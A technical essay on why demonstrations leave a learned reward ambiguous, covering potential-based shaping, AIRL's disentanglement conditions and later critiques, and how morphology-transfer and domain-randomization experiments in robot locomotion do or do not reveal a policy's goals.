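### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from the recorded behaviour of an expert, which may be a person or a trained policy. It is useful when showing a robot how to do a task is easier than writing a formula for the task. The main difficulty is that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

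Many of the alternatives come from *reward shaping*, which designers also use deliberately to speed up learning. They give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add a bonus for moving to a state with a higher one:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and the discount $\gamma$ is the factor by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay. Over a long run the bonuses cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state. The total reward of every plan from that state therefore changes by the same amount, so the best plan stays the same.

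An algorithm that sees only the expert's behaviour cannot tell $r$ from $\hat r$. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, states exactly which rewards are indistinguishable when the expert favours better actions but chooses with some randomness. Two rewards on states and actions produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by $\Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$ for some potential $\Phi$, where the average is over the states the action may lead to. Kang credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar in econometrics and to Cao and colleagues in reinforcement learning. More demonstrations do not remove this ambiguity. The average depends on what the actions do, and therefore on the body, so a learned reward may include a term specific to the old body that the old behaviour does not reveal.

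### Three cells and two buttons

For example, a robot might be in a row of three cells, with buttons marked "left" and "right". It receives a reward of 1 for each step it begins in the right-hand cell and 0 for every other step. If it pushes against a wall, it stays where it is. The discount is 0.9, and the learned reward happens to include potentials of 0, 1 and 2 for the three cells.

| Cell | True reward | Potential | Shaped reward for "left" | Shaped reward for "right" |
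|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Right | 1 | 2 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

For instance, moving right from the middle cell leads to the right-hand cell and earns a shaped reward of $0 + 0.9 \times 2 - 1 = 0.8$. With normal motors, the robot learns to go to the right-hand cell and stay there under either reward.

Now suppose someone reverses the motors and trains a new policy on the shaped reward, which still assigns the same values to the same buttons. At the left wall, pressing "right" now leaves the robot in place and earns 0.9 at every step, for a total value of $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$. Pressing "left" would move it to the middle cell, earn nothing immediately and have a total value of at most 8.01. Under this reward, the best policy from any cell is to go to the left wall and stay there, although the true reward there is zero. A policy trained on the true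 reward learns to press "left" and ends up in the right-hand cell.

The robot at the left wall has learned what its motors do and could have reached the right-hand cell. The new policy has correctly learned to maximize its reward. The mistake came earlier, when the algorithm picked one of many rewards that fitted the old body equally well. The retrained robot presses "right" in every cell, just as a frozen copy of the old policy would, so retraining has not helped.

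The failure comes from attaching the shaping bonus to the button. If the bonus instead depends on the cell where the robot lands, staying at the left wall earns $0.9 \times 0 - 0 = 0$, and the best policy is to move right in either body.

### Entangled and disentangled rewards

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a learned reward *disentangled* with respect to a set of dynamics if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under each of them. The button reward above is *entangled*, because it leads to the right policy only with the old motors.

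Their first theorem gives conditions under which a learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics:

1. The true reward depends only on the state.
2. The learned reward also depends only on the state, and it produces the optimal policy in the training dynamics.
3. The training dynamics are *decomposable*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, links can form chains, and every state must be linked to every other.

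Under these conditions the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant, because the two can differ only by a shaping term. Neither reward depends on the action, so the shaping term can't either, and all the states that the robot can reach in one step from a given state must have the same potential. The links then extend this equality to every state. With the same potential everywhere, the shaping term adds only a constant to the reward, which doesn't change which behavior is preferred.

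The three-cell row is decomposable because of its walls. From the left cell the robot can reach the left or middle cell, and from the right cell it can reach the middle or right. A robot that has to move to a neighbouring cell at every step breaks the condition, because nothing links the middle cell to the other two. For that robot, a reward of −1.8, 2 and −0.8 for the three cells produces the same behaviour as the true reward. It has to pass through the middle every second step, and from there it still prefers right to left. But a robot that can stand still will stay in the middle cell if it is trained on the same reward.

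In their second theorem, a converse, Fu and colleagues state that a reward which is disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. As worded, this is too strong, because a shaping bonus based on the actual next state depends on more than the current state but leaves the best policy unchanged under any dynamics. Their proof shows only that a reward attached to actions can fail when the actions' effects change.

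Their algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), tries to separate the reward from the shaping. It alternates between training a policy and training a classifier that estimates the probability $D$ that a step came from the expert rather than the policy:

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad f = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The policy earns more reward when the classifier labels its steps as the expert's. Once the policy matches the expert, the classifier's best output is $D = 1/2$, so $f$ must equal $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. Splitting $f$ into $g$ and $h$ is meant to put the shaping in $h$ and leave $g$ as the reward to carry to a new body. Without this split, $f$ rewards each action according to how likely the expert was to take it in the old body.

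Fu and colleagues checked this on random problems with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was still optimal after they replaced the dynamics. A policy trained on a reward over both states and actions was only slightly better than random.

### Later criticism of the conditions

Kang lists four requirements for AIRL to recover the reward: a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics, transitions that are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training that reaches an exact equilibrium. If any of these fails, the ambiguity returns. On the last requirement, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly notes that AIRL has no general guarantee of reaching the global optimum.

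Determinism matters because the proof requires all possible next states to have equal potentials. With random dynamics, only the average potential of the next state has to be the same for every action. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three states. From the middle state, the robot lands in each of the three with probability 1/3, and it never leaves the outer two. The middle state links all three, so the dynamics are decomposable, but the potentials can still differ. If those chances are the same whatever the robot does, its choices have no consequences and can't reveal which state it prefers.

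Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose a different condition, which *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also states as a theorem. The condition is that $P - I$ has rank one less than the number of states, where $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy and $I$ is the identity matrix. This applies only in the limit as the discount approaches 1, because the matrix in their equations, $\gamma P - I$, has full rank for any smaller discount. Kang's condition avoids this problem. Under it, behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when no non-constant potential gives a shaping term that is the same for every action.

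For robots, coverage may be the most serious of these requirements. A reward for closing the fingers with a straight elbow depends only on the state, so requiring a state-only reward doesn't exclude it. The theorem excludes it by assuming that the algorithm has access to what the expert would do in every state, including states where the cup is nearer or farther than in any demonstration.

### Ants with disabled legs

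The standard experiment on a changed body uses a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. Fu and colleagues learned a reward from an ordinary ant running forward. They then disabled and shrank its two front legs and used the learned reward to train a new policy for the damaged ant. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn to face forward and crawl on its hind legs. The ordinary ant had run sideways, so the new policy could not have succeeded by copying the old gait.

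Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) ran their own version of the test in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Both groups averaged their results over five runs, but their score scales differ, so each column should be compared with its own bottom row.

| What the researchers carried over | Fu and colleagues | Qureshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| State-only reward from AIRL | 130.3 | 175.5 |
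| State-action reward from AIRL | No forward movement | 46.1 |
| State-only reward from an older method, GAN-GCL | −43.4 | – |
| State-action reward from GAN-GCL | −44.8 | – |
| State-action reward with an added regularizer | – | 348.4 |
| The trained policy itself, without retraining | −58.8 | – |
| The true reward | 315.5 | 432.7 |

In both studies, the state-only reward led to about 41% of the score achievable with the true reward. Qureshi and colleagues, whose ants moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over, attribute the gap to the penalty on motor effort in the true reward for running. A reward on states alone can't represent that penalty, so the theorem's first condition is false for this task and the theorem doesn't guarantee full recovery.

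Their own method learns a reward on states and actions, and adds a regularizer based on *empowerment*, a measure of how much the agent's actions influence what happens next. The method reached 81% of the achievable score. This is consistent with the point that rewards attached to actions cannot be safe for every possible change of dynamics, since they may still work for one particular change.

GAN-GCL scored badly with either kind of reward, but Fu and colleagues found that it had trouble even with the original task, so its low scores are weak evidence about the change of body. AIRL's state-action reward is more informative, since AIRL could imitate the ordinary ant well. An ant retrained on that reward might be competently repeating movements that suited its old legs, or it might have learned nothing useful. The published scores measure only success by the true reward, so they can't distinguish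 these cases. Scoring the same ant by the reward it trained on would help, because a high score would indicate a wrong goal. Fu and colleagues did see something like a wrong goal in a maze where they moved a wall. The state-action rewards encouraged the agent to follow its old path, which the wall now blocked.

### Attempts to repeat the result

*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that learns a state-only reward by matching how often the expert visits each state. On the disabled ant, it scored 141.1, and the older maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning method scored 145.5. The paper's table also lists 130.3 for AIRL and 315.5 for the true reward. Fu and colleagues reported exactly the same figures, so Ni and colleagues apparently copied them instead of rerunning the experiment. The table's score for direct policy transfer, −29.9, is the earlier paper's score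 for the maze, not the ant. When Ni and colleagues ran AIRL themselves on ordinary benchmarks, it performed poorly despite heavy tuning.

Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021), in *OPIRL*, reran the experiment with two altered ants, one with legs twice as long and the other with two shortened front legs. They also introduced OPIRL, a relative of AIRL that reuses earlier experience to learn from fewer trials.

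| What the researchers carried over | All legs doubled in length | Two front legs shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from DAC, an imitation method | −4.1 | −39.4 |
| Policy from OPOLO, another imitation method | −23.5 | −47.2 |
| Reward from AIRL | −42.8 | −9.1 |
| Reward from f-IRL | 554.4 | 463.1 |
| Reward from OPIRL | 2,024.1 | 621.9 |
| The true reward | 5,419.4 | 729.9 |

The AIRL reward failed on both bodies. I would not read this as evidence of entanglement, because AIRL had already failed on the normal ant, and a reward that was poor before the body changed is little evidence of whether good rewards carry over. Given one demonstration, AIRL's policy scored −44.0 on the normal ant, while the expert scored 4,875.1. Hoshino and colleagues attribute that failure to too little training, since their benchmark runs lasted 1 million steps. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that AIRL needed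 about 9 million steps to learn the ant's reward fully.

The results for the other methods are better evidence that a learned reward can still work in a new body. OPIRL reached 85% of the achievable score with shortened legs but only 37% with legs of double length, where its results varied widely between runs. The scores alone do not show whether the reward was wrong for long legs or the new policy failed to learn to use them.

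Zhang, Liu and colleagues offer another explanation for AIRL's failures. Many later studies replaced its original training method with soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied. By their calculation, this bonus adds a term to the learned reward that depends on the expert's action probabilities, and therefore on the old dynamics. They recommend learning the reward with a method that lacks the bonus and using SAC only to train the new policy. In their tests on disabled and lengthened ants, this combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward, while learning the reward with SAC worked poorly. If they are right, the training method used to learn the reward in the old body can determine which goal the robot pursues in the new one.

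*oIRL* (2020) also reports AIRL scores for altered ants, including 134.3 for an ant with one shortened leg. This is close to the original 130.3 but doesn't replicate it, because the experiment carried over the trained policy without retraining it on the learned reward.

### What a second body adds

Observing the same expert in several bodies can remove much of the ambiguity about its reward. In one body, every alternative reward that fits the behaviour differs from the true reward by a shaping term built from that body's dynamics. For an alternative to fit the behaviour in a second body, the same difference must also be a shaping term under the second body's dynamics.

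In the three-cell row, two bodies are enough. Let $\Phi$ be the potential with normal motors and $\Psi$ the potential with reversed ones. For every cell and button, with $s'$ the next cell under normal motors and $s''$ the next cell under reversed motors, the two shaping terms must agree:

$$\Phi(s) - \gamma\,\Phi(s') = \Psi(s) - \gamma\,\Psi(s'')$$

This gives six equations. Comparing the two buttons within each cell shows that wherever $\Phi$ rises from one cell to another, $\Psi$ falls by the same amount. Substituting this back shows that all six potentials are equal, so the reward is fixed up to a constant, even if it may depend on actions. This works because an expert that wants the right-hand cell starts pressing "left" once its motors are reversed, while one that follows the shaped reward keeps pressing "right".

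The calculation assumes that the expert knows its new body and has worked out how to use it. Without an assumption like this, the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains. A frozen policy doesn't satisfy the assumption, because it makes the same choices in both bodies, but the method still returns a reward for it. The reward $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$ makes those choices optimal under any dynamics for an agent that also gets a bonus for randomness. The expected reward and the bonus cancel in every state, so no state is worth more than another. In the three-cell row, this reward is the only answer, up to a constant. It is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's empty explanations and doesn't help predict where the policy will end up in a new body.

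The successful ant experiments avoid this problem because the researchers had an explicit reward, separate from the policy, and retrained with it in the new body. A deployed policy may contain no separate reward to extract, and its owner may not retrain it after a motor fails. Fu and colleagues tested the closest match to that situation when they transferred an ant's trained policy directly. The ant had run almost optimally on four legs, but it did not move forward at all with two of them disabled.

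## What morphology-transfer experiments measure

The ant policy that Fu and colleagues transferred directly had controlled only one body before the transfer. Other researchers train a single policy on dozens or hundreds of bodies, then test it zero-shot on bodies it has never controlled. This is called *morphology transfer*, and it has produced the largest experiments in which the body changes while the policy's weights stay the same. Nearly all of these experiments report only each robot's reward or success rate on one task, usually moving forward.

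### One policy for many bodies

An ordinary neural network takes a fixed-length list of numbers as input and produces another fixed-length list as output. A network built for an arm with six joints has no input for the angle of a seventh joint and no output for its motor. Designers avoid this problem by using the same small network for every joint or limb, so adding a limb only requires running that network once more.

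The limbs still have to coordinate. NerveNet (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2018) treats the body as a graph, with a node for each part and a link wherever two parts join. Each node sends messages to its neighbours and combines what it receives with its own sensor readings before it issues a command, so a message from one foot needs several rounds to reach another. Shared Modular Policies (Huang, Mordatch and Pathak, 2020) puts an identical module at every actuator and passes messages from the limbs up to the torso and back down. In 2021, Kurin, Igl and colleagues used a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, which lets every limb use information from every other limb in one round.

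MetaMorph, which Gupta, Fan and colleagues published in 2022, adds a description of the body. Each limb is represented by a *token*, a list of numbers that serves the same role as a word fragment in a language model. The list includes the limb's current position, speed and joint angles, along with properties that are fixed for each robot, such as the limb's mass, shape and joint ranges. For each limb, the transformer computes how much weight to give every other limb and takes a weighted sum of their information. A decoder shared by all the limbs then turns the result into motor commands.

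Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, use an architecture called URMA, which works joint by joint. In simplified notation, it computes

$$z_j = w(d_j)\odot f(o_j), \qquad \bar z=\sum_j z_j, \qquad a_j=\mu\big(g(d_j),\,h(o_g,\bar z),\,z_j\big)$$

Here $d_j$ describes joint $j$ and its motor, $o_j$ is the joint's current readings, and $o_g$ is readings for the whole body, such as its tilt. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two lists element by element. Training fits the functions $w$, $f$, $g$, $h$ and $\mu$. The sum $\bar z$ has the same length for any number of joints, so the same weights can control very different robots. The function $\mu$ computes the command $a_j$ for each joint separately.

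Giving the policy a description of its body also affects what a failure means. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, the change of body is then informed, because the policy receives the length of its new legs before it takes a step. If the policy still fails, it had the information but may never have learned to use it.

However, no description of a body is complete. Engwegen, Horsch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* that a list of masses and lengths leaves out how strongly one limb's movement affects another. They therefore gave each limb a memory of its recent readings and commands, so that the policy can infer missing properties during movement. This makes the policy adaptive in the sense used here, even though its weights do not change.

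### Results on unseen bodies

Ai and colleagues tested whether the number of training bodies matters. They generated 1,012 simulated humanoids, quadrupeds and hexapods (six-legged robots), which differed in the size of their parts, the number of knees per leg and the range of their joints. They reserved a fifth of the robots for testing. They used reinforcement learning to train an expert policy for each of the others, then trained one policy to imitate all the experts' commands.

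On a test set that mixed the three classes, average reward rose from 18 with 5% of the training bodies to nearly 30 with all of them. More data from the same 5% soon stopped helping. When the researchers trained and tested within one class, quadrupeds and hexapods gained little beyond about 100 training bodies, while humanoids kept improving. *H-Zero* (2025) describes generating bodies this way as a form of domain randomization, which means varying a simulator during training so that the policy tolerates the variation.

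The best policy had trained on 817 bodies. It then walked on two real robots that were not among them, a Unitree Go2 quadruped and a Unitree H1 humanoid, although it did less well on the H1. When the researchers restricted one of the Go2's rear knees, the robot held that leg further back and limped steadily. (The paper's text puts the remaining range at 20% of normal, but a caption describes a 20% reduction, so the severity of the test is unclear.)

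Engwegen and colleagues worked with UNIMAL, a collection of simulated creatures with up to 12 limbs in widely varied arrangements. They trained on 100 of these robots and tested on 70 with limb arrangements not seen in training. The robots were rewarded for distance travelled on flat ground, a slope, rough terrain and a field of obstacles. In all four settings, adding memory to ModuMorph, a successor of MetaMorph, raised the average return on the unseen robots and improved the returns of most of them. Returns still varied greatly between individual test robots, ranging from 52 to 5,008 on flat ground.

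Getting up after a fall seems to transfer less easily than walking. *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (Spraggett, 2025) used seven simulated humanoids between 0.48 and 0.81 metres tall. The policy controlled only five kinds of joint that all seven robots have, and it received no description of the body. Spraggett trained it on six robots at a time and tested it on the seventh. A robot called Wolfgang got up in 72% of trials, but the other six got up in only 17–42%.

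The abstract's headline figure of 86% also comes from Wolfgang, after training on four robots that Spraggett chose to cover a continuous range of sizes and proportions. Training on three robots with extreme proportions gave at most 16%. The choice of bodies mattered as much as their number, so an average over unseen bodies depends heavily on how close those bodies are to the training set.

Przystupa, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Morphology-Aware Policy Transfer to New Embodiments*, measured how much further training improves a policy's returns on a new robot. They trained MetaMorph policies on 100 UNIMAL robots for ten million steps, rewarding them for running to the right as fast as possible, and tested them on six new robots. They then fine-tuned all the weights on each new robot for five million steps. The returns on flat ground were as follows.

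| Unseen robot | Zero-shot | After fine-tuning | Trained from scratch on that robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,868 | 4,281 | 3,754 |
| 2 | 1,703 | 4,553 | 3,840 |
| 3 | 254 | 1,636 | 2,192 |
| 4 | 4,392 | 5,545 | 3,727 |
| 5 | 1,849 | 5,020 | 4,086 |
| 6 | 4,432 | 5,559 | 3,609 |

Zero-shot returns ranged from 16% to 80% of the fine-tuned ones. Robots 4 and 6 performed better zero-shot with the shared policy than after training from scratch, but the difference was not statistically clear. The earlier training may have hurt robot 3's performance, but again the runs varied too much to be sure.

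The newest of these architectures is *RecMorph* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It lists the limbs in an order that follows the body's branches and passes information along the list in both directions. Unlike the memory in Engwegen and colleagues' design, this information does not carry over to the next control step. In training, RecMorph earned the highest average return on all five UNIMAL tasks, beating the best competing method by 4.9% on flat ground and by up to 48.1% on a slope. It also did well on unseen bodies and learned to control bodies with up to 30 limbs when trained on them.

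### What a low score leaves open

Robot 3's zero-shot return of 254 means that it made little progress to the right. It may have fallen immediately, crept along, or run quickly in circles. Falling would be a loss of skill, while running in circles might be worth investigating as a wrong goal, but the return does not distinguish between them.

In Rao and colleagues' other experiment, speed error alone would have hidden a large difference between two controllers. They trained shared policies on simulated versions of four commercial quadrupeds and reported speed error, distance, tilt and falls separately. The policies had trained on all four robots, so the experiment did not test transfer to unseen bodies. On a slippery floor, MetaMorph and another controller, Body Transformer, both missed the commanded speed by about 1.0 metre per second and advanced less than four metres on average, but MetaMorph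 had a fall rate of 36% and Body Transformer had one of 94%.

Most of the MetaMorph robots apparently stayed on their feet but covered almost no distance. Even this fuller record does not show what goal they were pursuing, because a robot that cannot grip the floor may look just like one that has learned to put balance ahead of speed.

A return also reflects both how well a robot does the task and how it moves. The reward Ai and colleagues used to train the experts has two terms for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, and sixteen penalties for such things as hard footfalls, jerky commands and unusual postures. Some penalties depend on the body. One applies when a joint passes 90% of its range, so a robot with a restricted knee incurs it at a smaller angle. Two robots can therefore follow their commands equally well and receive different returns. Ai and colleagues note that reward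 scales differ between classes, partly because humanoids hit the ground harder.

Success rates avoid this problem, but they can hide an orderly failure. Spraggett's reward gives up to 1 point per step for raising the head to a target height of 1.0, and up to 1 more for a vertical torso once the head is above 0.4. A robot that kneels with its torso vertical and its head at 0.5 earns about 1.08 of the 2 points at every step, so "kneel upright" is a plausible proxy for "stand up". A robot that knelt this way every time would have a success rate of zero, the same as one that thrashed on the floor.

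Some failures come from the interface between policy and body. RecMorph must list a body's limbs in some order, and several orders are equally valid. When Rao and colleagues swapped the list positions of limbs attached to the same part, without changing the physical robot, the return of policies trained with one fixed order fell by more than 60%. Varying the order during training reduced the drop to between 4% and 7%. Without such a check, an experimenter could mistake the effect of a reordered list for the effect of a new body.

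Researchers also need to check that the new body can do the task at all. Spraggett trained a specialist policy for each robot partly for this reason. The specialist for the tallest robot, NUGUS, mostly failed, but a shared policy trained on NUGUS and five other robots got it to stand up in 81% of trials. So although a specialist's success shows that the body can do the task, a specialist may fail just because its training went badly.

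Shah and colleagues provisionally treat quick fine-tuning as evidence that a policy was already capable. On uneven terrain, fine-tuning raised the return of Przystupa and colleagues' robot 3 from 137 zero-shot to 2,001, compared with 1,407 for training from scratch. The shared policy evidently contained something useful for that body. But the fine-tuning was not quick, since it took five million steps, half as many as the original training on 100 robots.

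These gaps are typical of how robotics studies test transfer. He and Xu observe that a headline success rate does not show what caused a gain. They graded one transfer claim from each of 185 papers and found that 145 isolated the effect of what was transferred. Only 15 of those also reported how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replications. Even a well-controlled transfer comparison shows only that something transferred helped the robot score better.

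### What a high score shows

A high zero-shot return is more informative. A robot cannot run fast in an unfamiliar body without considerable skill, so the skill must have survived the change. The policy's goal must also have agreed with the reward in the situations tested, which is good evidence against any proxy that would have led the robot elsewhere.

Changing the robot's body does not rule out any proxy goal that still coincides with the reward. A robot rewarded for running to the right across an open plain may be trying to get away from its starting point. If no test separates these two goals, the robot will earn the same return in all 70 unseen bodies whichever one it has. Success in another body would be further evidence of its skill, but not of which goal it has.

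Training on many bodies can remove one kind of proxy but not another. If a hundred arms of different lengths all learn to reach for a cup that always stands in the same place, the proxy "straighten the elbow, then close the fingers" misses the cup with nearly every arm. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' notation, its α, the share of training episodes that penalize the proxy, is close to 1. The proxy "reach for that spot on the table" still earns the full reward with every arm, so its α is zero, and removing it requires moving the cup.

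Training on varied bodies therefore protects best against goals defined in terms of the body, which a change of body is most likely to expose. The protection is weaker if the policy can distinguish the training bodies and learn a separate habit for each. Rao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the robot from RecMorph's internal signals. The classifiers were right 84% of the time before the limbs had exchanged information and 61% of the time afterwards, so the signals still contained much of the information about the robot's identity. Unseen bodies are a good test for such habits because there is no particular reason to expect a habit tied to one body to work in another.

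### When the target is an input

Experiments reveal more about goals when the target can vary. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Diversion for Efficient Morphology Control and Policy Transfer*, observe that earlier controllers of this type generalize across bodies but need training from scratch for each new task. Their controller, DivMorph, receives the task as a written instruction. They trained it on five tasks with 100 UNIMAL bodies, then tested it on five new tasks, including navigating to a point and moving a box, using both the original bodies and 100 new ones.

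DivMorph learned the new tasks faster than the alternatives. Older controllers that carried over a whole policy sometimes did worse than training from scratch, especially when the new task, such as moving a box, called for very different behaviour. A robot trained to cross terrain might pursue the wrong goal by ignoring the box and running on, or it might go to the box and fail to move it. Feng and colleagues scored each run only by the reward for the requested task. Scoring the same runs by the rewards for all ten tasks would show whether a robot that failed at one task was competently doing another.

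Navigation offers a simpler version of this comparison. GNM and ViNT, two models that steer wheeled, legged and flying robots, receive a picture of the destination along with current camera images. They output waypoints, which are short displacements to travel next, and each robot's controller converts these into commands for wheels, legs or rotors. An experimenter could show the same robot pictures of several places and record where it goes. Travelling smoothly to the wrong place is a different kind of failure from wandering or crashing.

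The shared waypoints also limit what such an experiment can reveal about the body. If a leg motor weakens, the robot's own controller has to compensate, and the change may never reach the navigation policy. The policy does receive the new view from a higher or lower camera, and any difference between the waypoint it requested and where the robot went. Arrival at the wrong place would also need a further check, because the policy might mistake one doorway for another from an unfamiliar camera height and so be wrong about where the target is.

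In whole-body humanoid control, the target can vary and the policy has to control each joint. In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion*, Xue, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on randomly generated humanoids with 12 to 32 working joints. The policy has 32 numbered joint slots, with zeros in the unused ones. Its inputs include commands for walking speed, turning rate, body height and posture, so an experimenter can change the target without changing the body.

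They tested it on 12 simulated humanoids left out of training, and reported whether each robot stayed up separately from how closely it followed its commands. All 12 stayed up in every test. The average error in forward speed was 0.084 metres per second, compared with 0.060 for specialists trained on each robot. On seven real humanoids commanded to walk at 0.6 metres per second, the average error ranged from 0.062 to 0.131. The skill transferred to the new bodies and the robots largely followed their commands, which is stronger evidence about their goals than a high return for running forward.

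The same design could help diagnose a robot that stays upright but follows speed commands badly. If it walks at the same speed whatever the command, it is ignoring the command. If it always walks a fifth too fast, it may be miscalibrated, like the ants on stilts. Average errors do not distinguish these cases, so the experimenter would have to record the robot's speed for each command.

Xue and colleagues' policy includes an estimator, trained alongside the controller, that infers the robot's speed and height from its joint and motion sensors. Its estimates can help identify miscalibration. Suppose a robot with unusually long legs walks at 0.8 metres per second after a command for 0.6. An estimate of 0.6 would suggest that the policy is aiming for the commanded speed but relying on a wrong estimate. If the estimate is 0.8, the estimate is correct, and the fault must lie in the policy's control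 of the legs or in its goal.

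## Randomized training and damaged joints

Many policies in morphology-transfer experiments receive a description of their new body. A robot whose motor wears out during a job receives no such description, and its designers cannot plan for every fault. But they can train the policy in simulation on so many different bodies that a worn motor is just another variation. This training makes robots more skilful in changed bodies, but there are reasons to doubt that it gives them better goals.

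### Training in many simulators

*Domain randomization* began as a way of moving policies from simulators to real robots. No simulator matches a real robot exactly, and a policy that has known only one simulator may rely on its quirks. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, used the method to teach a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table:

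1. They chose ranges for 95 physical properties. Each link of the arm could weigh between a quarter and four times its normal mass, and the controller gains, which set how strongly the motors respond, could be between half and double their normal values. The puck's friction, the time between commands and the noise in the sensors also varied.
2. At the start of each training episode, they drew a random set of properties μ and, separately, a random target.
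3. The policy tried to push the puck to the target in that simulator. It received −1 for every step when the puck was away from the target and 0 when it was there.
4. They adjusted the weights to raise the average total reward over all the random draws.
5. After about 100 million steps, they put the policy on a real arm without further training.

In symbols, the fourth step looks for the policy π that maximizes

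$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho_\mu}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\pi,\mu)}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big],$$

where $\rho_\mu$ is the distribution of simulators and τ is what happens when the policy runs in one of them.

On the real arm, a policy trained without randomization failed in all ten trials. With randomization, a policy that saw only the current state succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and one that also had a memory succeeded in 89% of 28. When the researchers left the time between commands out of the randomization, the success rate with memory fell to 29%.

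Randomization cannot make up for every flaw in a simulator. He and Xu describe a 2018 project on a four-legged robot in which engineers first had to improve the simulated motors and then randomize only what remained uncertain.

### Tolerating a changed body or inferring it

A policy without memory can only tolerate variation between bodies, because it must respond to a given state the same way in all of them. Memory lets a policy infer which body it has by comparing its recent commands with the resulting movements.

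Suppose an arm must move its hand a distance $d$, and the motor moves it $k$ times the commanded distance. In half of the training episodes $k$ is 0.5, and in the other half it is 2. For a policy without memory, the command with the smallest average squared error is $d\,\mathbb{E}[k]/\mathbb{E}[k^2]$, or about $0.59d$. The weak motor then covers 29% of the distance and the strong one 118%. The policy can still reach the target by measuring the remaining distance and moving again, but the weak motor needs many moves. A policy that stores its first command and the result can calculate $k$ and finish on the second move.

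If the motor may instead run forwards or backwards, so that $k$ is 1 or −1, the average of $k$ is zero and a policy without memory does best by staying still. It stays still because it has no information about which command would help, though an observer might mistake this for a goal of staying still.

In *RMA* (short for rapid motor adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) built a walking controller that infers the physical conditions it is operating under. In simulation, they varied the friction, motor strength (by up to 10% either way) and load (up to 6 kg) of a 12 kg four-legged robot. They first trained a base policy that received a summary of the true values. Then they trained a second network, the adaptation module, to estimate that summary from the last half-second of states and commands. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second, and no weights change.

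In simulated tests on slightly wider ranges, RMA succeeded in 73.5% of trials, compared with 62.4% for a policy trained only to tolerate the variation and 76.2% for one that received the true values. Without the adaptation module, RMA's base policy succeeded in 52.1%.

The load tests on the real robot are more informative about goals. With more than 8 kg on its back and the module switched off, the robot rarely fell but did not move forward. With the module switched on, the same base policy usually walked with loads of up to 12 kg. Since better information about the load was enough to get the robot moving, its stillness is better explained by miscalibration than by a proxy goal such as "stay upright and save effort". Such a goal was plausible because the reward penalized effort and jerky motion. When Kumar and colleagues applied the full penalties from the start of training, the policy learned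 to stay in place, so they had to introduce the penalties gradually. The comparison is small, with five trials per condition.

### Recovering from damage

Some robots recover from damage by searching for a new way to move. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used a simulator to build a map of about 13,000 gaits for a six-legged robot, with a predicted speed for each. After damage, the robot tries a promising gait, measures its real speed and revises the predictions for similar gaits. It stops when a gait's measured speed is at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait on the map.

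With one leg missing, a standard hand-designed gait moved the robot at 0.04 metres per second, while the search found gaits with a median speed of 0.21. With two legs missing, the speeds were 0.05 and 0.17. The robot typically recovered from damage in about a minute and eight trials. The same method let an eight-jointed arm drop a ball into a bin under 14 kinds of joint damage.

In both cases the designers supplied the goal as a measurement, speed for the walker and distance from the bin for the arm. The search can fail to find a good movement, but its goal stays fixed. A trained policy that adapts without measuring its reward could start to pursue a different goal.

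The policy that controls OpenAI's robot hand is an early example. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained it with *automatic domain randomization*, which sets the ranges during training. Training starts in a single simulator calibrated to the real hand. The algorithm repeatedly tests the policy with one property at the edge of its range, then widens the range if the policy does well and narrows it if the policy does badly. A separate program works out how to solve the cube and gives the policy one step at a time, either turning the top face or flipping the whole cube.

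Solving a full scramble required 43 such steps. On the real hand, the best policy averaged 26.8 successful steps and completed all 43 in two of ten trials. A policy trained with hand-chosen ranges averaged 1.8 successful steps.

The researchers disabled a random joint of the simulated hand after the policy had successfully flipped the cube ten times. The chance of failure jumped, then gradually fell as the policy gained experience with the broken joint. The policy never did quite as well as when the joint had been broken from the start, perhaps because its memory still reflected the intact hand. Simple classifiers could predict the cube's size from that memory with over 80% accuracy, although the policy was never trained to store it.

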